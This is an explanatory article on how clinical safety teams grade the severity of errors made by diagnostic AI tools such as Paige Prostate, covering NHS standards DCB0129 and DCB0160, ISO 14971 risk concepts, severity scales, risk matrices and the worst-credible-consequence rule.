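# Severity classification of errors made by diagnostic AI in clinical practice

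## How does an error by a diagnostic AI become harm to a patient?

Severity classification is a step in the clinical safety work done before a hospital starts using software. A team of clinicians and safety engineers lists the ways the software could contribute to hurting a patient and grades how bad each injury would be. English law requires this kind of assessment. NHS England describes two mandatory standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the measures against it and the remaining risk. The log is used to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

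The method is older than AI. It fits diagnostic AI a little awkwardly because the software produces information, which can injure a patient only after someone acts on it.

Diagnostic AI is software that helps to find or name a disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of systems that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, point out growths in live colonoscopy video, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and propose diagnoses from a written case. Other tools examine scanned slides of tissue. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a tool that writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. According to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, far more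 of them in radiology than in any other specialty.

A diagnostic AI's output usually reaches the patient through a clinician. Most approved deep-learning tools only support a clinician's decision, according to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025). There are exceptions, though, and since September 2026 a European certificate has allowed one breast-screening AI to report normal mammograms without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

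### Kinds of error

Jia and colleagues published real examples from prostate cancer diagnosis. A clinician takes thin cores of tissue from several parts of the prostate. The laboratory slices, stains and scans them, and a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) looks for cancer on the slides. Paige Prostate, a commercial AI in use at three English hospitals, labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the most suspicious spot, shades the tissue it classes as benign and proposes a grade. A tool like this can make at least five kinds of error.

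- A false negative is diseased tissue that the AI passes as healthy. Before researchers adjusted its threshold, the prostate AI in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) missed cancer on three slides, all of them high-grade.
- A false positive is the reverse, healthy tissue that the AI flags as diseased. One of Jia and colleagues' patients had a benign slide, with some inflammation, that Paige Prostate labelled cancerous.
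- The AI can be right about the slide and wrong about the place. In a second patient it correctly flagged a slide, but its marker sat on benign tissue while the cancer, 0.6 mm of it, lay elsewhere.
- It can find the disease and misjudge the grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which in practice runs from 6 for the least aggressive growth patterns to 10 for the most. For a third patient the AI proposed 8 and the pathologist reported 7. Grade steers treatment, so a score that is too high can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that the patient did not need, and one that is too low can leave a dangerous tumour under observation.
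- The output can come late, or never. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist with three AI tools whose results all arrive at different points in the reading of one scan. A pathologist whose AI result is missing can simply report the biopsy without it. A late alert for acute stroke is more dangerous, since treatment depends on minutes and a team that has come to rely on the alert may lose them.

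Each of these is an error only by comparison with a reference standard, the diagnosis that the assessors treat as correct. This comparison mostly works for the presence of cancer but is less reliable for grade, because good pathologists disagree with one another about it. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, compared Paige Prostate with pathologists who had not yet seen its output. The two gave the same grade group (a five-step version of the Gleason score) in 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital and 50 of 98 at another. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all the others. Jia and colleagues therefore call such a grade "discrepant" rather than "wrong".

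### Hazard, harm and two probabilities

Safety teams take most of their vocabulary from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices (third edition, ISO 2019). A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an AI output that calls a cancerous slide benign. Harm is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. For a diagnostic tool, it mainly means harm to health, including what patients suffer from late or unnecessary treatment. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and teams grade it on a fixed scale.

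Likelihood is the probability of an event, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which event is meant. An AI may produce a certain hazard every week but almost never cause the harm that could follow. In the standard, risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that the harm occurs, not merely the hazard. A risk control is anything that prevents a hazard or limits its effect. ISO reserves that term for the process of choosing and applying such measures, but Jia and colleagues, like many others, use it for the measures themselves.

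In the standard, a hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which a person is exposed to the hazard. In a missed cancer, for example, the AI might label a slide as not suspicious, and the pathologist might agree and sign a benign report. The patient is then in a hazardous situation, because their care is based on a false report. The harm occurs over the following months or years, as the untreated tumour grows and perhaps spreads.

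Sources differ on which points in the chain from error to injury they call the hazard and the harm. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* warns that incorrect information harms nobody directly and is only one element in a chain of causes, so many companies use the word "hazard" only for the last element. *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Digital Health*, by Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis, lists "incorrect diagnosis" as a harm. By ISO's definition it is not yet one, because no injury has happened. A team that treats the wrong diagnosis as the harm has to assign a single severity to an event whose consequences range from none to death.

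The standard's annex splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, so that

P = P1 × P2.

In an invented example, 1,000 men with prostate cancer have biopsies, and the AI passes all the slides of 20 of them as clear. Pathologists correct 18 of the 20 errors (90%). The other two men receive a false all-clear, and the resulting delay harms one of them. If the hazardous situation is the false report, P1 is 2 in 1,000, P2 is 1 in 2, and the probability of harm is their product, 1 in 1,000.

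A team could equally say that the hazardous situation begins when the wrong output appears on the pathologist's screen. P1 is then 20 in 1,000 and P2 is 1 in 20. The product is the same, but the effect of the pathologist's checking is now included in P2 instead of P1, so P1 values from different hazard logs may not be comparable.

If the correction rate falls to 50% for the same patients, ten men go home with a false all-clear and five of them come to harm. The risk rises fivefold, even though the AI performs exactly as before.

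Real teams seldom have such figures. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) calls splitting probability into P1 and P2 helpful but not mandatory. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), a forum exchange between two practitioners, O'Leary argued that the split is a teaching device that nobody should use in practice. It has considerable teaching value for diagnostic AI because it separates the software's accuracy, which a manufacturer can measure in advance on stored slides, from what happens afterwards, which depends on the hospital.

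One hazardous situation can also lead to harms of quite different severity. Van Vroonhoven advises assessing each harm as a separate risk, not only the worst one, because a milder harm that happens often may carry the greater risk.

### One missed slide, two outcomes

The same false negative can be harmless or fatal, and a biopsy with many slides shows why. The laboratory at the hospital Jia and colleagues describe cuts each block of tissue at three depths and spreads the three sections over two slides. Each patient has several blocks. Across the three hospitals, Browning and colleagues counted at least about 14,000 slides in 1,613 cases, or about nine per case. The AI judges each slide separately, but the pathologist combines the slides into a finding for each sampled site and then into one diagnosis for the patient, so a false negative on one slide may not change the diagnosis.

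Suppose the AI passes one cancerous slide as benign but correctly flags three others that show the same tumour. The patient is still diagnosed with cancer and enters treatment or surveillance, so the error very likely has no consequences. However, this hospital reports the highest Gleason score found in any specimen. If the missed slide held the most aggressive tissue and the pathologist missed it too, the patient's reported grade could be too low. The number of cores with cancer also has some bearing on whether surveillance is suitable.

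If the AI misses the only slide with cancer, it flags nothing in the case. If the pathologist agrees, the report is benign and the patient may leave the cancer pathway. The harm then depends on the tumour. A small low-grade cancer usually grows slowly, and a later test may find it in time, but a high-grade one can spread before anybody looks again.

Browning and colleagues call the first effect "forgiveness". The more slides a case has, the more chances the AI has to catch the cancer on at least one. If the AI missed 5% of cancerous slides, and each miss were independent, the chance that it flagged nothing would be 1 in 20 for a patient with one cancerous slide, 1 in 400 with two, and 1 in 8,000 with three.

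Assuming that an AI's errors on slides from the same patient are independent can understate the risk of a missed cancer, because whatever makes it miss a tumour on one slide may well make it miss the tumour on the next. Two of the three high-grade slides that the AI missed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* came from the same patient, and the cancer looked much alike on both. Both study pathologists, working blind, had correctly diagnosed the first of those two slides as cancer of the highest grade group.

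With false positives, by contrast, more slides increase the risk of error, because one false flag is enough to make a healthy patient's whole case look suspicious. If the false-positive rate is 2% per slide and slides are again treated as independent, about one in six healthy patients with nine slides would have at least one flag. Whether a flag causes harm depends on the pathologist, who can dismiss it, order another stain to check it, or wrongly accept it.

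### The clinician as a risk control

Whether an error harms the patient therefore depends largely on how the clinician and the AI work together. The two main arrangements are the second read, in which the clinician reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the concurrent read, in which the clinician can see the output while making the diagnosis. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate's cancer detector for second reads only. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the output is for use after the pathologist's initial review and not as the primary diagnosis. The British and European approvals cover both arrangements.

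Browning and colleagues tried the AI first as a second read and then concurrently. In the second-read phase, pathologists locked their report in a study database before opening the AI's results, and certain disagreements went to a colleague or led to further staining. The diagnosis or grade changed for 21 of 386 patients, and for 5 of them the change could have affected treatment. In the later concurrent phase, pathologists could open the AI's results from the start.

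In theory, a second read protects better against an AI false negative than a concurrent read does. The pathologist has already searched the slides without help, so an AI miss can cause harm only if the pathologist then abandons a recorded opinion. In a concurrent read, a "not suspicious" label can affect how long the pathologist looks at the slides.

The first read is not fully separate from the AI result, because knowing that the result is coming can change how a pathologist reads the slide. In the second-read phase, one pathologist saw a tiny doubtful spot, leaned towards calling it benign and considered ordering a stain, but held off, expecting the AI to flag the spot. The AI did flag it, and it turned out to be cancer. If the AI had missed it, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain.

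In either arrangement the clinician counts as a risk control, because a clinician who spots the error can stop it from harming the patient. For almost every hazard of Paige Prostate, Jia and colleagues list as controls the instruction that pathologists make the final decision and training in how the tool fails. They hold that clinicians are "highly effective at preventing harm from reaching patients". Without that assumption, many errors would look grave rather than mild.

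ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in three groups, as van Vroonhoven explains: first, a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible; second, protective measures such as barriers and alarms; and last, information for users, which includes warnings, instructions and training. An instruction to check the AI's output belongs in the last group, and its effectiveness depends on how well people follow it each time. Browning and colleagues' results favour the tool, but they warn that over-reliance could lead to a missed cancer and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide.

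Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) list both over-reliance on the AI's advice and unwarranted aversion to it as hazards in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. In their analysis, the clinician who serves as the safeguard is also a source of new hazards. They argue that ISO 14971 does not fully capture these hazards because it focuses on risks that lead directly to patient harm.

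When the AI works alone, no clinician corrects its errors at the point of care. Sánchez cites a trial of an autonomous system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The system detected 87.2% of cases with no specialist reading the images on site. At that rate, about 13 in every 100 people with the disease would be wrongly told they don't have it.

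## What scales are used to grade severity?

No single severity scale covers all diagnostic AI. In England, suppliers and hospitals mostly use a five-grade scale that accompanies the national standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. Manufacturers working to ISO 14971 write their own scales, and European law sorts whole products into classes. Hospitals also grade incidents after they happen, using scales that measure something different.

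### The five English grades

Two safety cases written for the NHS use the same definitions of the severity grades, which depend on how bad the injury is, how soon the patient should recover, and whether it happens to one patient or several. Harris (2020), in *Clinical Safety Case Report*, used the grades to assess a specification for connecting decision-support software to the systems that urgent-care staff use for triage. The other safety case covers the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which concerns the sharing of care records. In the table, "quick recovery" means that doctors expect recovery in the short term, and "slow recovery" means that they do not.

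| Grade | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset; inconvenience; anything negligible | – |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset; inconvenience |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma |
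| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; a condition with a prognosis of either; severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | – | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; a condition with a prognosis of either; severe injury with slow recovery |

The definitions leave "severe" and "short term" to the team's judgement. They also make "major" a very broad grade. It covers a man who dies of a missed prostate cancer and, arguably, a man left permanently incontinent by an operation for a cancer he never had. It also covers a patient who is still alive but whose cancer became incurable during a delay, because that is a condition with a prognosis of death.

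### One patient or several

Any given injury rises by exactly one grade when it affects several patients instead of one. A single death is therefore never catastrophic.

On the English scale, severe injuries to several patients who soon recover count the same as one death, and permanent incapacity in several patients counts as worse than one death. Johner Institute, a consultancy, advises manufacturers to keep such comparisons, such as whether two injured people are worse than one dead person, out of their scales.

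The number of patients affected matters more for software errors than for a clinician's. A pathologist's misreading usually affects one slide, but software that fails on a particular growth pattern, or on images from a particular scanner, may fail in the same way at every hospital running the same version until someone notices. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a paper from an international forum of device regulators, lists the speed at which software can be scaled up among the factors that complicate its risk.

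It is less clear what "several patients" means. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in March and another in June, for unrelated reasons. If a team counts these misses together, nearly every fatal error by a widely used tool becomes catastrophic, and the top grade no longer separates the worst errors from other fatal ones. If the team always counts patients one at a time, it ignores faults that the software repeats across patients. A sensible test is whether one cause could injure several patients before anyone had a realistic chance to notice. A faulty update that made the AI flag fewer slides would meet this test, but a single odd-looking tumour would not.

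An older English scheme, the Department of Health and National Patient Safety Agency's *Incident grading and stakeholder reporting* (2001), graded incidents by the number of people affected "at one time". It placed incidents affecting more than 50 people in the top class, with concerns about cervical screening as an example. It also graded a single death as catastrophic.

### From severity to a risk rating

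The team combines the severity grade with a likelihood to get a risk rating from 1 to 5.

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ratings determine what the team has to do next.

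- 4 and 5 are unacceptable. The team must eliminate the risk or bring it down to an acceptable level.
- 3 is undesirable. The team should try to reduce the risk, and may accept it only if further reduction is impractical.
- 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than the benefit is worth.
- 1 is acceptable without further action.

The likelihood levels are defined in words, without numbers. "Very high" means certain or almost certain, and "high" means reasonably expected in most cases. "Medium" means "possible". "Low" means the event could occur but in the great majority of cases will not, and "very low" means its chance is negligible or nearly so.

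Suppose the 1,000 men with prostate cancer in the earlier invented example are one hospital's patients over a year. The AI misses the disease in 20 of them, and one of the 20 dies as a result. The severity is major because a patient has died. The likelihood depends on whether the team is rating the chance of a missed cancer, which is 20 in 1,000, or the chance of a death from one, which is 1 in 1,000.

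| Event | Chance | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given man with cancer dies because of an AI miss | 1 in 1,000 | Very low or low | 2 or 3 |
| A man whose cancer the AI has missed dies because of it | 1 in 20 | Low | 3 |
| At least one such death occurs during the year | About 63% | High | 4 |
| The AI misses at least one cancer during the year | Almost 100% | Very high | 5 |

The AI, the pathologists and the patients are the same in every row. The yearly figures treat the men as independent. The last row is a mistake because it pairs the severity of the harm with the likelihood of the hazard. This mistake is easy to make, and Harris's definitions of likelihood are even headed "Hazard likelihood definitions". The other three rows are all defensible, and they range from tolerable to unacceptable.

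There is also about a one in four chance of two or more deaths in the year. A team that treats those deaths as a single event affecting several patients would grade the event catastrophic and rate it 4, whether the team called the likelihood low or medium.

The matrix is also coarse. If the correction rate falls to 50%, as in the earlier example, the chance of death for a man whose cancer the AI missed rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. The team might raise the likelihood from low to medium, but a major harm rates 3 at both levels, so the rating would not change.

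### Which controls count in the first rating?

A hazard log usually has one rating for the initial risk and another for the residual risk, which remains after the team adds its controls. It can be unclear whether a pathologist's check should count towards the initial rating or only the residual one. Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the English standards, argues in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that the standards do not settle such questions. It finds that organisations fill in the "existing controls" column of NHS England's template in very different ways.

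The guidance describes existing controls as measures that are in place now and will stay in place once the software is running. Pathologists already read every biopsy, but checking the AI's output is a new task, so it is not an existing control. If the team counts it as one anyway, they will set the initial rating on the assumption that pathologists catch most of the errors, and the log will have no rating for the risk without these checks.

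Safehand treats common clinical practice, professional training and the limits of the product's intended purpose as existing controls. It counts all other controls as additional, and these affect only the residual rating. This is consistent, but it means the initial rating already includes much of the protection that the pathologist provides.

### Legal force and the current review

NHS bodies usually describe the two standards as mandatory, as in NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. *Complying with NHS digital clinical risk management standards*, from the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service, warns developers that the NHS will not be able to use a product that cannot meet DCB0129.

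According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is a weaker duty than "mandatory" suggests. It generally means they must take the standards seriously and have a good reason for departing from them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A change in force since July 2025 replaces "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers, but the current versions, published in 2018, do not.

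Each standard also consists of a specification, which sets the requirements, and implementation guidance, which suggests ways to meet them. According to NHS Digital, users are responsible for how they meet the requirements. They could therefore use other severity scales.

Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* reports that the patient safety minister, Gillian Merron, confirmed a consultation in a September 2024 letter. NHS England then held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and all identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants also widely supported risk-based tiers of requirements, as in medical device regulation. NHS England accepts that AI and other new technologies bring risks that the current standards do not adequately address.

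The public consultation opened on 29 June 2026 and closed on 11 September. NHS England asked 41 questions, including whether other standards should replace these two, whether they should apply to medical devices at all, and whether the guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. The question about medical devices could matter most for diagnostic AI, which is usually a medical device. NHS England did not ask directly about the severity grades or the matrix, although it did ask respondents to name terms that need clarifying.

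NHS England has promised a report that will summarise the responses and propose how to revise the standards. It says that some new guidance or templates may come quickly and that other changes will take longer. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the report. Some respondents have published their views, including Flashman (2026) in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*. Hospitals are still using the 2018 versions of the standards.

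### Scales that manufacturers write

ISO 14971 defines severity as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard" and leaves the manufacturer to define the grades. The Johner Institute recommends basing them on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient died, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it shortens life by more than a set number of months. Labels like "serious" need written definitions so that different people can reach the same grade years apart.

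Some of the choices in designing a severity scale are ethical. The Johner Institute asks whether a permanently stiff knee is worse than a brief danger to life that leaves no lasting damage, and whether losing two months of life counts for more when a patient has only six months to live. A scale might measure how severe the harm is at its worst, how long it lasts, or the total over time. Many existing scores measure only acute harm, so they are a poor fit for a missed cancer, which may cause no symptoms for a year and then shorten the patient's life.

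Johner Institute also warns against mixing probability into severity. A grade called "potentially fatal" is wrong because the chance of death belongs on the likelihood axis. Lowering the severity grade because "the pathologist would notice" is the same mistake. A pathologist who catches most of the AI's misses makes death less likely, but an uncorrected miss is just as harmful. A team that also lowers the likelihood for this reason counts the pathologist's check twice.

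Manufacturers also decide which risks are acceptable. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe how this works under the EU Medical Device Regulation for an imagined AI that looks for lung cancer on X-rays. The manufacturer states the intended use, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, adds controls and judges the result against its own policy on acceptable risk. If the statement of intended use is incomplete, the estimates will probably be too high or too low.

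The authors think this order of work fails for large language models, which can answer questions outside the stated use. In their example, the tool is meant for suspected lung cancer, but a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess. A severity grade based on the consequences of a missed cancer does not obviously apply to a wrong answer about an abscess.

### Classes for whole products

Rule 11 of the same EU regulation classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the severity of the harm that decisions based on it may cause. The default is class IIa. Software goes into class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and into class III, the highest, if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software in a higher class faces closer scrutiny before it can go on sale.

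Rule 11 assigns one class to the whole product, whereas a hazard log grades each hazard separately. The class does not depend on the number of patients, and the rule accounts for likelihood only through the word "may". The wording also does not lower the class when a clinician makes the final decision. Under a strict reading, a cancer-detection AI could fall in class III, since a wrong diagnosis of cancer may be fatal.

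In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to rewrite Rule 11 and move some software into lower classes. Rule 11 keeps its current wording until an amendment adopted by the European Parliament and the Council takes effect.

N81, a 2025 paper from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sets out what manufacturers and regulators should consider before they classify products under their own laws, but does not classify products itself. One of its suggested questions, which closely follows Rule 11, is whether decisions based on the software could cause death, irreversible or serious deterioration in health, or surgery. It mentions catastrophic, critical, serious, minor and negligible as possible grades of severity but does not define them.

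In N81, IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to calculate the probability that software will fail, so it suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the probabilities of the later events that lead to harm. For the invented hospital, this means assuming that the AI has missed a cancer and asking what happens next, which gives the 1 in 20 in the earlier table. This approach stops a team from dismissing a grave harm because the AI did well in tests, but it makes the risk estimate depend entirely on how well clinicians catch errors.

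The paper also recommends assigning a risk category before adding any risk controls. For the same hospital, that means assuming no pathologist corrects the AI, in which case half of the men with a missed cancer would die because it was missed. An initial rating in England, by contrast, already includes existing controls.

N81 also uses "harm" more broadly than ISO 14971. For software, it suggests counting reduced effectiveness, such as bias in the information given to a doctor, as harm even when no patient is injured. This may help regulators spot indirect effects, but in a hazard log it would blur the line between a misleading output and the injury that may follow, so a team could no longer grade the two separately.

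### Potential harm and actual harm

Apart from the 2001 scheme, teams use the scales described so far to rate in advance the harm an error could cause. After an incident, a hospital also needs to record the harm the error did cause. The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety (2009) has five degrees of harm for this purpose.

- None: the patient has no symptoms and needs no treatment.
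- Mild: symptoms are mild and any loss of function is small or brief. The patient needs little or no treatment.
- Moderate: the patient needs a further operation or other treatment, stays longer in hospital, or has long-term harm.
- Severe: the patient needs life-saving or other major treatment, loses life expectancy, or has major long-term harm.
- Death: on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward.

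The same error can be at the top of a scale of potential severity and at the bottom of a scale of actual harm. Suppose the AI labels the only slide with a high-grade cancer as not suspicious, but the pathologist sees the tumour anyway and reports it, and the patient starts treatment on time. The potential severity is major, because the patient could have died of an untreated cancer, but there is no actual harm. A hospital that recorded only actual harm would enter a zero for this near miss, and would keep entering zeros even if the AI missed a cancer every week, as long as pathologists kept catching them.

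The 2001 scheme graded every incident twice, once for its actual impact and once for the risk if something similar happened again. The depth of the investigation depended on the grade, not on whether the incident was a near miss. Assessors graded the future risk by its "most likely consequences", a milder test than the worst credible consequence, and were advised to grade up if in doubt.

US veterans' hospitals use the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* to score both events and near misses ("close calls") from 1 to 3. A catastrophic event or close call gets the highest score, 3, at every level of probability, even "remote".

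A zero for actual harm can also be provisional. If the pathologist misses the cancer too, nobody knows at first that there is an incident to grade, and the patient may feel well. The 2001 guidance allowed staff to regrade an incident as facts emerged, which is important for prostate cancer because most cases grow slowly.

### The same word for different grades

The names of the grades can mislead anyone comparing hazard logs. English hospitals use more than one scale. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from a mental health and community trust, has a general scale of five grades on which "minor" is the second-lowest. Business Services Organisation (2026), a body in Northern Ireland's health service, has a matrix with the same five names.

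| Rank | English digital safety | RDaSH and Business Services Organisation | IMDRF's examples | WHO (actual harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Second | Significant | Minor | Minor | Mild |
| Third | Considerable | Moderate | Serious | Moderate |
| Fourth | Major | Major | Critical | Severe |
| Highest | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Death |

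Ratings from the two matrices are not equivalent either. A 5 is the worst possible rating in the English digital matrix, but the Northern Irish matrix multiplies the severity and likelihood scores, so its ratings run up to 25 and a 5 can mean a rare catastrophe. The two can even put the same pair of risks in opposite orders. The Northern Irish matrix rates a rare catastrophe below a possible harm of the second grade (5 against 6), while the English one rates a catastrophe of very low likelihood above a second-grade harm of medium likelihood (3 against 2).

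"Significant" is the word most likely to mislead a reader of the Paige Prostate case, because it is the highest grade in Jia and colleagues' analysis but the second-lowest of the English digital grades. In the English grades, "significant" harm to one patient means a minor injury with slow recovery or significant psychological trauma.

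## What makes a consequence the worst credible one?

An error can have several possible outcomes, so a team has to decide which one to grade before it can use a severity scale. The usual rule in safety engineering is to grade the worst credible consequence, meaning the most serious outcome that could reasonably happen. A team could instead grade the worst imaginable outcome, the most likely one, or the worst one observed so far.

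### One missed nodule, four grades

Suppose an AI marks nodules (small spots in the lung) on chest scans, and a radiologist also reads every scan. Most small nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. On one scan the AI leaves a small nodule unmarked. The table uses the English grades.

| Candidate | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Worst imaginable | The miss comes from a fault that hides small nodules at every hospital with the software. Nobody notices for years, and dozens of patients die. | Catastrophic |
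| Worst credible | The nodule is a cancer. The radiologist misses it too, it spreads, and the patient dies. | Major |
| Most likely | The radiologist sees the nodule anyway, or it is harmless. | Minor |
| Worst yet observed | In the tool's first six months, one patient learned late of a nodule and suffered significant psychological trauma. | Significant |

The worst outcome observed so far is a poor guide to the worst credible one when a tool is new. It depends on how long and how carefully people have looked, and on the first day of use there are no outcomes to grade.

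The most likely outcome depends on which cases the team considers. Across all the nodules that the AI misses, it is no harm, but among cancers that the radiologist also overlooks, it may be later and heavier treatment. Two teams could therefore both write "most likely consequence" in their logs and mean different things.

Whether a consequence is credible can also depend on how the AI is used. If radiologists read every scan, it is hard to believe that a fault could make the AI miss nodules everywhere for years, because they would keep finding nodules it had not marked. If the AI reported normal scans without a radiologist, the same fault could go unnoticed for much longer, and the team would have to treat that outcome as credible.

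### The rule in air traffic management

*Severity Classification Scheme*, guidance from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out the rule in some detail. It applies at the stage of a project when assessors ask what would happen if part of an air traffic system failed. It has five severity classes, from 1 (accidents) to 5 (no immediate effect on safety). Two of EUROCONTROL's four methods for setting safety objectives use the worst credible effect of each hazard, and the other two consider all its effects.

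Assessors choose a class using indicators such as how many aircraft the hazard affects, how long it lasts and whether controllers have a backup. Two indicators apply only when assessors are looking for the worst credible effect: how well controllers and flight crew could still cope with difficult conditions, and how easily they would notice and diagnose the problem. A misleading indication that nobody detects points to class 1, while a clear warning that staff can easily interpret points to class 4 or 5.

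A nodule that the AI fails to mark is worse than a crashed program. The radiologist can see that a program has crashed and read the scan without it, but nothing on the screen shows that the AI has missed a nodule.

Ease of detection affects how probable an accident is, not how bad it would be. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its indicators take some account of likelihood. The worst credible consequence therefore depends partly on probability, because outcomes below a certain probability don't count. The guidance gives no figure for this cut-off. Any such cut-off is hard to reconcile with the Johner Institute's advice to keep probability out of severity grades altogether.

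### What the English standards ask for

*A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) reproduces the definitions in DCB0129 and DCB0160. Hazard identification covers "known and foreseeable hazards", and risk combines the severity of harm to a patient with "the likelihood of occurrence of that harm". The definitions do not contain the word "credible", and these two do not specify which harm to grade when a hazard could lead to several.

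In a thesis, White argues for using the worst credible consequence. White's view carries some weight because NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the catalogue entry for DCB0129, lists White as the standard's business lead. But not all NHS bodies have followed this approach.

- TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from a mental health trust in the north of England, takes "a typical, real-world view" of severity and likelihood and leaves out exceptional cases.
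- In the safety case for its *Core Information Standard*, the NHS lists "most likely consequences" alongside potential clinical impact.
- NHS Fife's *Glossary*, from a Scottish health board, defines a consequence as the "most predictable" one.

Two English hospitals could therefore run the same AI under the same standard and severity scale, yet grade a missed nodule three steps apart. A team looking for the worst credible consequence would call it major, while one looking for the typical consequence could call it minor.

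### How a panel reaches a grade

At TEWV, a clinical safety officer runs the hazard workshop. The officer must be a registered clinician with no delivery targets that could conflict with giving objective safety advice. The manufacturer demonstrates the product, then clinicians, patients or carers, the project team, and IT and information governance staff look for risks and existing controls.

The panel brainstorms using the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT). Its members break the clinical process into tasks and ask what would happen if each one went wrong. For the lung AI, they might ask, "What if the AI does not mark a nodule?" White notes that the quality of the results depends heavily on the facilitator, and that participants in a badly run workshop can spend much of their time on trivial issues.

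Panels can also mix up the parts of the chain from error to injury. White sent a questionnaire to 221 health organisations and got answers from seven people. All seven picked the correct definition of a hazard, but none correctly labelled all four parts of a simple scenario in which wrong codes in a record made a risk calculator give a wrong result and a patient received unneeded statins. Two of the seven left that question blank. Seven people cannot represent the NHS, but White found the same confusion in real hazard logs. Typical entries described a technical fault, such as "loss of N3 connection" (N3 was the NHS's broadband network), but not what would happen to a patient, so nobody could grade their severity.

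White solves this by writing each entry as a chain of events that ends with what happens to the patient. The lung AI might leave a cancerous nodule unmarked, so the radiologist reports the scan as clear, the patient gets no follow-up, and the cancer spreads and kills the patient. White developed the method for health software that is not a medical device, but it suits diagnostic AI well.

Once the panel has written out the chain of events, it can identify which controls would have to fail for the error to cause harm. To grade the severity of a nodule missed by the AI, the panel has to assume that the radiologist misses it too, because otherwise there is no harm to grade. The radiologist's skill counts only towards the likelihood of harm, as do later safeguards, such as a family doctor who orders another scan because of a persistent cough.

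A consequence may not be credible if it depends on many separate failures. But the panel should be careful with this argument, because the failures may have a common cause. For example, a faint nodule beside a blood vessel is hard for both the software and the radiologist to see.

TEWV counts only the controls typical of the care setting in its initial rating, much as Safehand does. The choice of controls should seldom affect the severity rating, since White observes that the severity of a health software hazard is generally difficult to reduce.

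TEWV asks for hazards that are "credible and realistic" in the care setting but sets no standard of proof. For a missed cancer, the best evidence often comes from errors that did not involve AI. A tumour grows in the same way whether a radiologist or an algorithm missed it, so a panel that knows of deaths after human misses can treat death as a credible consequence without waiting for one after an AI miss.

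Incident reports can also help show which consequences are credible. White cites a review by Magrabi and colleagues of 850 safety events involving health IT, reported in England between 2005 and 2011. Only three resulted in death, but that is enough to show that deaths linked to health software are credible.

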